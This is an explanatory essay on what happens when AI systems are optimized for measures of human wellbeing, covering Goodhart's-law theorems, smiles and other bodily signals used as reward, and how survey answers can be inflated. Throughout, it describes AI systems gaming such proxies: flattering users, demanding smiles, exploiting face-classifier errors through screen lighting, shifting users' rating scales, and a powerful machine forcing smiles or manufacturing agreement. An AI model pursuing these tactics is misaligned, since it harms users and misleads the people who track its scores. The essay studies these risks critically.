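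To represent increasing optimization pressure in the model, let the score count λ times as much against the cost of effort, so that w = λ and s = 3λ. If harm is proportional to manipulation, more pressure makes the change in wellbeing larger but doesn't affect whether it is a gain or a loss. But harm may grow faster than manipulation, as when one compliment is harmless but twenty a day distort someone's view of their own work. Suppose the harm is 0.05·s². At λ = 1, 2 and 3, the score rises by 10, 20 and 30 points while wellbeing changes by +0.55, +0.20 and −1.05, so a company tracking only the score would miss the decline in wellbeing.

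In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, there is a proxy for which some limited amount of optimization is better than none, even if the proxy contains very little information about what its designer wants. They also prove that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed score for outcomes will end in catastrophe unless the score contains an enormous amount of such information. The second proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others. This assumption seems too pessimistic for wellbeing, since someone who learns that flattery misleads novelists can guess that it misleads painters too.

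Goldilocks' law doesn't specify how much optimization is right. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. In the model above, that point depends on how fast the harm grows, which can't be learned from people who have never been exposed to the manipulation.

### Heavy tails

How far selection can safely go also depends on how often the score is very wrong. The tail of a distribution is the range of its extreme values. Adult height has light tails, because nobody is twice as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy upper tail, because some people are many thousands of times richer than average. X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is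 usually because one of them is huge. If a score is true value plus a heavy-tailed error, the very highest scores will therefore mostly result from enormous errors.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out how the average true value of the selected options changes as selection narrows to a smaller top-scoring fraction. They first assume that the score's error is independent of the true value. If both follow bell curves, the average keeps rising. If the true value has a ceiling and the error has an exponential tail, the average rises and then levels off. If the error instead has a heavier, power-law tail, the average rises and then falls back to what a random choice would give. But if the true value has the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide to true value among the highest-scoring options.

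A high correlation offers little protection in the power-law case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the score correlates with the true value at ρ, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. When people answer the same wellbeing question twice, a few weeks apart, their answers agree far less closely than that.

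They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users' tastes drift toward whatever they have already been shown. The score used to choose the algorithm captured users' original tastes correctly but underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the highest score reached a true satisfaction of 986, less than 2% of the 56,539 reached by the best algorithm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this as evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with true satisfaction overall and still select a very bad algorithm.

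Developers often penalize a model during training for drifting from its original behavior. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally in almost every conversation but score a million points in one out of 100,000. This raises its average by 10 points, while the penalty for such a rare departure can be tiny. The model's true value may then be no higher than before training. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

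A rating from 0 to 10 can be off by at most 10 points, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out this particular catastrophe. Time spent and message counts have no such natural cap. But a bounded score can still fail if its errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad options and noisy only for middling ones. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest scores all come from middling options with large positive errors, so selecting only the highest scores gains no true value.

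Dependence between a measure's errors and quality seems to matter in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. But earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against small reward models eventually made outputs worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors depend on quality.

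Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study cases where a measure's error depends on true value. If value and error follow a joint bell curve and value varies more than error, the score's correlation with value among the top options falls to zero, but value itself keeps rising. They call this case benign, and it shows that a vanishing correlation is not by itself a sign of harm. In their other case, the largest errors occur where true value is lowest, as could happen if the loneliest users gave a companion app its most inflated ratings. Selecting for high scores then drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

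The theorems lead to opposite conclusions under different assumptions, and nobody has measured how the errors in wellbeing scores are distributed once a system is raising those scores. Maier and colleagues conclude from some of this mathematics that harm is plausibly the default result of strong optimization, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

### What the score leaves out

A measure can be accurate about everything it covers and still cause harm when a system optimizes it, because it omits other things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where limited resources are divided among several features that people care about, and the measure covers only some of them. They prove that if optimization settles into a stable state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could still improve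 its score by moving resources from an omitted feature to a measured one.

One example is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement quality, because community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure.

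Suppose, for example, that the two scored features start at 3 each and the two omitted ones at 6.4, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources toward the scored features, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when the scored features are at 7.07 and the others at zero. The score rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1. A user's evening is limited in a similar way, so an extra hour of pleasant conversation with an assistant takes time from sleep, friends or something else.

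Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger claim that optimizing any incomplete score eventually makes things arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level. Second, some omitted feature must be able to fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth disputes how much that theorem explains. Neth first objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso, since features may have floors that prevent disaster. If all four features in the recommendation example start at 3, with resources to spare, fully optimizing the partial score still raises the total from 12 to 14.1. Neth also objects that the theorem's main condition is too strict, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Partial scores can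 plainly do harm on those views too.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Optimizing the partial score then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The example that starts at 18.8 meets the condition, because the total can't exceed 17.3 when community wellbeing is zero, but the example that starts at 12 doesn't. Neth's condition is easier to apply to wellbeing, since you only have to ask whether any amount of what the score counts could make up for losing, say, all of a person's friendships. Like the original theorem, though, it concerns the long run and can't be used to predict how soon the decline begins.

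The two papers also differ on remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that overall value can keep rising if the system leaves the omitted features unchanged, or if people keep revising the score to cover whatever currently matters most. Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge both remedies require. They can't hold the omitted features steady without measuring them, or revise the score well without knowing how much each one matters. Neth finds it more practical to stop optimizing when things get worse, but people would have to notice the decline, which may come late or have other causes.

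### Questions to ask of any measure

A measure that correlates with wellbeing isn't necessarily a good target. It also matters how much the system can influence people's answers. An assistant that asks users how they feel controls the wording and timing of the question, as well as its side of the conversation beforehand. It has much less control over what the same people tell a national statistical office.

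If a system can raise a measure by manipulating people, whether the measure holds up depends partly on how much easier manipulation is than help. A compliment takes one sentence, while helping someone sleep better may take weeks, so a rating that responds to both will mostly reward compliments. A measure can still be useful despite some manipulation if real help raises it almost as easily.

A person who notices manipulation can discount it, for example by moving a slider that the app had preset at 9. But people may enjoy flattery even when they recognize it, and slow changes are hard to notice. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, users' tastes change along with the content, so a user might never feel that anything was wrong.

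The timing of the harm also matters. Suppose that, in the earlier model, each unit of manipulation adds 3 points to today's score but lowers wellbeing, and next month's score, by 2.5. A system trained only on today's score chooses three units of manipulation, and wellbeing falls by 6.5. If training counts both scores and help still adds 1 point per unit in total, manipulation adds only 0.5 points per unit. The system then chooses half a unit of manipulation, and wellbeing falls by 0.25. Counting the later score prevents most of the damage, but only if the people who were harmed are still there to answer next month.

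## Can a machine read happiness from faces?

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building AI that would love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build the recognizer into more intelligent machines as their source of reward, positive for happiness and negative for unhappiness. Meta's experiment with heart emojis similarly used predicted hearts as the reward.

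In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that the recognizer might score a tiny picture of a smiley face as highly as a smiling person, so a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. In an email to several discussion lists that June, Hibbard also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recognizer more accurate than people, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures.

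Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two images apart is different from deciding which of them counts as a smile. Suppose a recognizer has learned from photos of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. The photos include no molecular smiley faces, so a rule that counts these as smiles fits the photos as well as a rule that doesn't. People reject the molecular smiley faces because they know what the recognizer is for, which the photos don't show. Yudkowsky compares this with a possibly untrue story about an army neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photos were taken on cloudy days.

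Yudkowsky then supposes that the recognizer counts exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work, but a powerful enough machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard had revised the proposal in 2004 so that the recognizer would keep learning from whether people agreed with it, but Yudkowsky replied that a machine could then manufacture the agreement too.

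The exchange mixes the question of whether something other than a smile can fool the recognizer with the question of whether a real smile shows that a person's life is going well. Better recognizers help with the first, as Hibbard argued, and current software can easily tell an emoji from a face. Even a perfect smile detector can't determine the second, because a photographer can get someone who isn't happy to smile just by asking.

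### How often do happy people smile?

To infer happiness from a smile, software needs the probability that a smiling person is happy. That depends on how often people smile when they are happy and how often they smile when they aren't. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) calls an expression reliable if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific if they rarely make it otherwise. ("Reliable" here doesn't mean consistent on a retest.) The paper also asks whether the pattern generalizes across situations and cultures, and whether independent evidence confirms that people felt the emotion. For reliability and specificity, it counts rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

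Specificity matters most when a system is optimized to raise the score. Suppose a webcam checks a user at 100 random moments, and the user is happy at 60 of them. If the user smiles at a quarter of the happy moments and a tenth of the others, the camera records 19 smiles, 15 of them (79%) at happy moments. Now suppose an assistant learns to get a polite smile at half of the 40 other moments. The score nearly doubles to 35 smiles, though the user is no happier, and only 43% of the smiles are now at happy moments.

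Even when AI systems aren't optimizing them, facial expressions are only weakly linked to feelings. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, people showed the full predicted expression in about 13% of cases, or 23% counting partial expressions. The intensity of the expression correlated with the intensity of the reported emotion at 0.30. They conclude that these emotions don't reliably occur together with their predicted expressions. According to Barrett and colleagues, it is also largely unknown how often people show an expression without feeling the corresponding emotion, because most studies don't report it.

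Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They calculate that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology.

The two sides are applying different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is strong for psychology, where most outcomes have many causes, and it is good evidence that emotions affect faces. But it is a weak basis for judging any one face. If smiling and happiness follow a joint bell curve with that correlation, someone who smiles more than average has about a 60% chance of being happier than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A company can remove random errors by averaging over thousands of users, but averaging doesn't help if its product makes everyone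 smile more for reasons other than happiness.

Witkower and colleagues also object to the choice of studies. Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies that follow the same person through several emotional episodes and left studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness. These exclusions make a big difference. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviewed laboratory experiments on how closely each person's smiling followed their own feelings.

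| What people reacted to | Average within-person correlation between feeling and smiling |
|---|---|
| Jokes, cartoons and funny films | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant pictures | 0.04 for men and 0.36 for women in one experiment, about 0.30 overall in another |
| Sounds | about 0.20 |
| Imagined happy scenes | 0.19 |
| Words | about 0.10 |

In other experiments in the review, single jokes made 57% of people smile, and a clowning experimenter made everyone smile fully, with their eyes as well as their mouths. So a smile is a fairly good sign of amusement but a poor sign of most other pleasant feelings. This makes smiles a problematic target, because amusement is also one of the easiest feelings to produce on demand. An assistant could get a smile by telling a joke to a user who is about to lose their home, without improving the user's situation.

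In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, and filmed them describing those times alone in a room. Smiling was a distinctive feature of only eight emotions, such as elation and positive surprise. Nine others had different distinctive features, such as a turn of the head for interest, and five, including admiration, had none. The analysis compares positive emotions with one another, so it doesn't show that people rarely smile when they are interested, but it suggests that a system rewarded for smiles would favor elation over interest. The researchers left out calm and peacefulness because these last longer than a typical emotion, although statistical offices ask about calm when they measure wellbeing.

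Software can look at more than the mouth. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish different emotional experiences, based on 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan. A system that reads the whole face should therefore do better than one that counts smiles, at least while nobody is trying to influence people's expressions.

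### Smiling at someone, and smiling on request

People often smile to communicate. A Duchenne smile, which lifts the mouth, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, has a reputation as the sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other showed a Duchenne smile. Interaction with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did.

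The wrinkles around the eyes don't separate happy smiles from unhappy ones either. In the recordings coded for *No smile like another*, they appeared in 57.1% of younger people's smiles during positive feelings and 57.1% during negative feelings. The sample was small, at 80 smiles, but the result agrees with earlier research. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* reexamines the studies that supporters of the Duchenne smile had cited, and concludes that none shows it to be purely a sign of good feeling.

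Smiling also depends on culture and on whether other people are present. For *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, researchers filmed Dutch and Chinese children after they won or lost a game, alone or in pairs. Of the 92 recordings that contained a smile, 47 followed a win and 45 a loss. Among the smiles after a win, 12 came from Dutch children alone and 12 from Dutch children in pairs, compared with 4 from Chinese children alone and 19 from Chinese children in pairs. A company that compared smile counts between the two countries could easily mistake a difference in manners for a difference in wellbeing.

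The meaning of a smile depends on context, even when professional actors are trying to convey a particular emotion. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, studied 604 photographs of actors playing out written scenes. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions, including happiness, with even moderate reliability and specificity. One group of very similar smiling poses came from scenes of happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

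Smiling on request might still do people some good. Psychologists use the term facial feedback for the effect of facial movements on feelings. In a well-known experiment from 1988, people who held a pen between their teeth, which pulls the mouth into something like a smile, found cartoons funnier than people who held it between their lips. Neuroscience News reported that seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment for a *Registered Replication Report* and did not find the effect. But in a later experiment with 3,878 people in 19 countries, people felt happier when they copied a smiling face or deliberately moved their own face into a smile.

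The effect is small, though. Across nearly 140 studies, facial movements changed reported emotion by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. If moods follow a bell curve, someone who has posed a smile has about a 58% chance of feeling better than the average person who hasn't. An app that displays "Smile to continue" would make nearly everyone smile but only slightly improve some people's moods, so most of the rise in its facial score would not reflect better moods.

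### Training a system on people's faces

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) tried something like Hibbard's proposal on a small scale in *Learning via social awareness*, using a model that draws simple sketches of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. In a pilot study, seven people rated the quality of 30 sketches while a webcam filmed their faces. The ratings correlated positively with facial expressions of contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches, trained a second model to predict the reaction to any sketch, and used its predictions to steer the drawing model toward sketches that people would smile at.

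When 76 people looked at sketches from the old and new models in random order, the new model's sketches drew significantly more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also moved in the right direction, but not significantly. In another test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the new model's 2,843 times to 1,770, or 62% of the time. The researchers had not trained the model on these choices, so they were a held-out measure, and they showed that the quality of the sketches rose along with the facial score.

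But the optimization pressure was very light, with fewer than 70 training examples for each kind of sketch, and some smiles already had little to do with quality. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings or at their own face on the webcam, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. The model also seems to have learned that people smile more at cats with big, smiling faces, which is harmless in a sketch but worryingly similar to Yudkowsky's example. Viewers' faces also grew sadder as they saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session. Jaques and colleagues mention earlier research in which people smiled when they were frustrated, and a system that learned from those smiles would learn to frustrate people.

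*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger study, in which visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained a character in a Super Mario game. Visitors pressed one key to reward the character and another to punish it, while a camera filmed their faces. The researchers told some of them that their expressions would also help train the character, although only the keys did. Some also saw how well their family or friends were doing. Using data from 498 people, the researchers then tested whether a neural network could predict from two seconds of video which key a person had pressed.

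| What visitors experienced | Correct guesses from the face |
|---|---|
| Neither condition | 66% |
| Told that expressions count | 70% |
| Saw others' scores | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers then replayed the recorded sessions and trained the character on the guesses from faces instead of the actual reward and punishment keys. In the three less accurate conditions, the character learned little more than it would have from random feedback. In the most accurate one, it reached a game score of around 10, compared with around 20 when it learned from the keys. Li and colleagues didn't try live training from faces, partly because someone might smile for reasons unrelated to the game.

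Faces are appealing as a measure largely because people react without being asked to. Yet the museum visitors' faces were easier to read when they thought their expressions counted, which Li and colleagues attribute to exaggeration. An expression put on for a machine is an approval rating. It shows whether the person wants more of the same, which may have little to do with how their life is going.

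The European Union's AI Act now restricts emotion recognition, which it defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as faces, voices or heart rate. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, it generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires companies using it on people to tell them. The Act's preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability among its reasons, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues found in the research.

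The rules' definition doesn't cover an assistant that infers a user's mood from typed words, because the assistant uses no biometric data. Detecting an obvious expression such as a smile doesn't count either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. It is unclear how the definition applies to a system that learns to make people smile without labeling anyone as happy.

### Would voice, heart rate or brain activity work better?

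A developer worried about fake smiles might add a microphone, a smartwatch or a brain scanner. As the table shows, these make some kinds of manipulation harder but not others. The table's last column is a judgment about how the measures work, since the studies above didn't test them under optimization.

| Way to raise a facial score | Example | Would other bodily measures prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
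| Amusement | The assistant opens every conversation with a joke | No, because the amusement is real and may show in all of them |
| Politeness | A friendly animated face smiles, and users smile back | Partly, because people control their pulse less than their face or voice |
| Asking for a smile | The app won't continue until the user smiles | Mostly, because posing has little effect on mood |
| Choosing whom to film | The camera turns on only after good news | No, because the app can choose when to record anything |
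| Fooling the classifier | The app changes the light on the user's face | Only this version, because other sensors make other mistakes |

An AI system could fool the classifier by simpler means than making molecular smiley faces. Manokara and colleagues note that automated face coding can mistake shadows for muscle movements, and a phone app could change those shadows by adjusting the brightness of a screen a few inches from the user's face. Le Mau and colleagues gave up on using software in their study because trained human coders found that it got certain movements systematically wrong. A system rewarded for the software's output could learn to exploit such errors even if nobody told it about them.

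Voice shares most of the weaknesses of the face, since people can sound cheerful on purpose and many jobs require it. Heart rate and sweating are harder to fake, but they mostly show how worked up someone is, and a racing heart can come from joy, fear or climbing stairs. Barrett and colleagues report that these measures do not distinguish one emotion from another reliably and specifically. A system can also influence them directly. For example, an app rewarded for lowering users' heart rates could get them to sit still.

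To learn which pattern in brain recordings indicates happiness, researchers first need to know when people are happy, and they have no objective test for that. Barrett and colleagues point out that the whole field faces this circularity, and that researchers most often settle it by asking people how they feel. A brain measure calibrated this way can be harder to fake than an answer on a screen, but any errors in those answers carry over to it.

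All these sensors also measure affect at best, and even an accurate reading of the body can be misleading about wellbeing. A parent up at three in the morning with a sick baby will look exhausted and have a fast pulse, but may still say, if asked the next day, that few things in life are more worthwhile.

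## How far can people's answers be moved without making them better off?

Asking people about their life as a whole can reveal things that cameras and heart monitors can't, such as a tired parent's belief that the night was worthwhile. But the average answer also depends on people's moods, the earlier questions, who is asking and who replies. An AI system can use any of these to raise the average without making anyone better off. If it talks with people for months, it may also change what they expect from life, which makes it hard to decide whether a higher answer reflects a real improvement.

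### Mood at the moment of asking

The best-known evidence that mood affects these answers is Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's 1983 paper *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, which reports two experiments. In the first, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, and those who described a happy one then rated their lives higher. The second, with 84 people, tested the effect of the weather. Simonsohn's *Rain & Happiness* (2015) reports that a research assistant phoned students at the University of Illinois, either on the first sunny days after a long grey period or on days in the middle of a rainy one. Students were more satisfied with their lives on the sunny days, by 1.7 points on a 10-point scale, but only if the caller hadn't drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people consult their mood when they judge their lives,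 and discount it when they notice that it has an irrelevant cause.

An effect of 1.7 points is hard to believe because, as Simonsohn points out, the gap between people who married and people who lost a spouse in the past year is only about 1.5 points. Other researchers matched weather records to 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey and found basically no effect. A study of about a million Americans found no effect either, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Schwarz objected that the 1983 experiment was about mood, which the large surveys didn't measure, and Simonsohn agrees that the theory could be right even though the weather result looks wrong. More recently, PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier?* described a large study in which same-day sunshine had more effect on the life satisfaction of outdoor workers, young adults and parents of small children.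 But sunshine may improve the day of someone who spends it outside, so that part of the effect isn't necessarily false gain.

Experiments that change people's mood directly have had mixed results. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes one in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. The pleasant room raised their ratings of their lives overall but lowered their satisfaction with their own housing, presumably because their dormitories seemed worse after an hour in a nicer room. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers successfully put people in good or bad moods but found little or no effect on their answers about working conditions, health and personality. They found hints of an effect on job satisfaction, but they ran so many tests that these could be due to chance.

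Mood probably affects life evaluations, but much less than the weather study suggested. The null results from large surveys are only partly reassuring about AI systems, because weather has a tiny effect on most people's mood, while an assistant can compliment someone seconds before asking how life is going.

### Which questions come first

Researchers have better evidence about question order. In January 2008, the polling company Gallup began phoning 1,000 Americans a day and asking them to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible life). It was an election year, so interviewers asked about politics first. The economist Angus Deaton used the poll to study the recession in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, and found that the largest changes in people's ladder scores came from changes to the questionnaire.

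In January 2009, Gallup dropped the political questions for a randomly chosen half of respondents. Over the next three months, people who still got those questions placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than people who didn't. According to Deaton, roughly three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the national average by that much. In April, Gallup began following the political questions with one about whether people were satisfied with their personal lives, and the gap shrank to less than 0.1. In the uncorrected data, the day of that change looks like the biggest improvement in American wellbeing of the whole period, though a real rise of that size would normally require income per person to more than double.

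Gallup later re-estimated its 2008 figures as if nobody had been asked the political questions. The average life evaluation rose from 6.5 to 6.8, and the share of Americans it classed as "thriving" rose from 45.1% to 48.9%. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that asking people about the direction of the country lowered their life evaluations only if they disapproved of that direction.

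The effect was smaller on other answers. People who got the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be satisfied with their standard of living and 1.7 points more likely to report a lot of stress the day before. Their reports of happiness, enjoyment and smiling didn't change. These questions came later in the interview than the ladder, so it's unclear whether the answers are harder to influence or people had stopped thinking about politics by then.

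In *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, asking university students to rate parts of their lives before life as a whole raised the average overall rating and made the ratings more reliable and valid. But if a company added those questions between two surveys, the resulting rise in the average would not mean that people were better off. Gallup could measure its mistake only because it had randomly split the sample. A company that changes its assistant and its questionnaire in the same month has no such comparison.

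### Pleasing whoever asks, and using the scale differently

People may also give higher answers to be polite or to look good. According to the OECD, average wellbeing is higher when people answer by phone than when they answer in person, and most studies find it lowest on the web. Wanting to please or impress the interviewer can't be the whole explanation, because that should make answers highest in person. Schwarz and Fritz Strack described a more direct test in a 1999 review. People reported higher wellbeing to an interviewer than on a private form, but not when the interviewer had a severe disability, perhaps because boasting would have felt tactless. But the experiments were small and came from the same research tradition as the weather study.

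Larger experiments suggest that the wish to please a researcher has only modest effects. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) hinted to participants what result the researchers expected. Across 11 standard tasks, they estimated that such hints could shift behavior by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, about a quarter of a point on a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) told respondents the hypothesis and in some cases paid them to confirm it, but this did not consistently change their answers.

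In those experiments, though, people were answering researchers they had never met and would never hear from again. Someone who has confided in a companion app every night for a year may not want to tell it that life is getting worse, especially if the app has a name and seems to worry. We can reasonably expect a larger effect there, but we can't tell from these experiments how large.

An assistant might also teach its users to use the scale differently. Suppose it often describes ordinary days as "a solid 8", and users who used to call such days a 7 start calling them an 8 too. Their average rises by a point without any change in how they feel. Calibration questions, such as rating the darkness of circles, would reveal this only if users had started giving higher numbers to everything, not just to their own lives.

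### Who fills in the survey

An average also depends on who answers. Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin (2013) compared people by how many calls a University of Michigan survey needed to reach them. Women were happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but men were happier among those who were hard to reach. More calls could therefore have reversed the survey's conclusion. An assistant that asks for ratings only when users open it gets them mostly from people who are easy to reach.

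Some respondents may now not be people at all. The DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints the abstract of a paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI system that completes surveys on its own. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human, and called this a potentially existential threat to online surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the threat has several forms. A person can ask a chatbot for help with an answer, or give an AI agent a link to a survey. It's much harder for an agent to keep up a credible account on a survey platform, where staff check identities and look for odd patterns across many surveys, and they argue that Westwood never tested this. (One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise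 it.)

The best direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to 712,930 surveys and tasks they had submitted. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share showed no detectable increase in over three years. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The study didn't cover other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

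The estimated share of survey respondents who use AI to answer varies widely between platforms. In surveys of 250 people, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

If people's true average on a life-satisfaction question is 7 and AI systems always answer 10, a 1% share of AI answers raises the average to 7.03. A 10% share raises it to 7.3, a change half as large as the effect of Gallup's political questions. Wellbeing surveys are vulnerable to AI answers because many of their questions require only a number. Prolific's detector of AI-written text doesn't check choices, ratings or exact answers, which were involved in over half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all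 60 in which the study's instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

Better detection of AI respondents is only a partial solution. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily catch naive use of AI but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person, though a method that combined several behavioral clues did better. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026, Pew Research Center) similarly concludes that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but no single method does it reliably. For now, AI respondents are a small problem on well-run platforms. But most of the people in these studies just wanted to finish a survey and get paid, and the problem could grow wherever someone profits from a higher average.

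### When the person changes

So far, the person giving the answer has stayed much the same. Health researchers have long dealt with patients who change. Suppose Maria rates her quality of life at 7 before a serious illness and at 7 again a year later, although she now tires easily and has given up running. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, describe three changes that could explain this:

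- Recalibration is a change in standards. After months in hospital, Maria gives a 7 to a life that she would once have given a 5.
- Reprioritization is a change in what matters. She cares less about running and more about her sister.
- Reconceptualization is a change in what a good life means to her. She used to think of achievement and now thinks of peace of mind.

Together, these are called response shift. If Maria has only recalibrated, her life has got worse even though she still answers 7. But if she has come to value time with her sister and now has more of it, her life may be as good as before.

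Researchers can look for recalibration by asking Maria today to rate her life before the illness. If she now says it was a 9, she has lost 2 points by her current standards. But her memory may be wrong. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik compared what people remembered with what they had said at the time. Happy people tended to overstate how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people to understate it. In 2006, Schwartz and colleagues pooled studies of response shift and found effects that varied but were mostly small.

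Still, people can be more satisfied after a large change in health than outsiders expect. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Many described finding new purpose or balance, which suggests that lowered standards don't explain all of their satisfaction.

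### Is contentment with less a real gain?

Philosophers worry about people who become content with a bad situation because they see no way out. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes without choosing to, because wanting something out of reach is frustrating. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want more attainable things, as a Stoic might.

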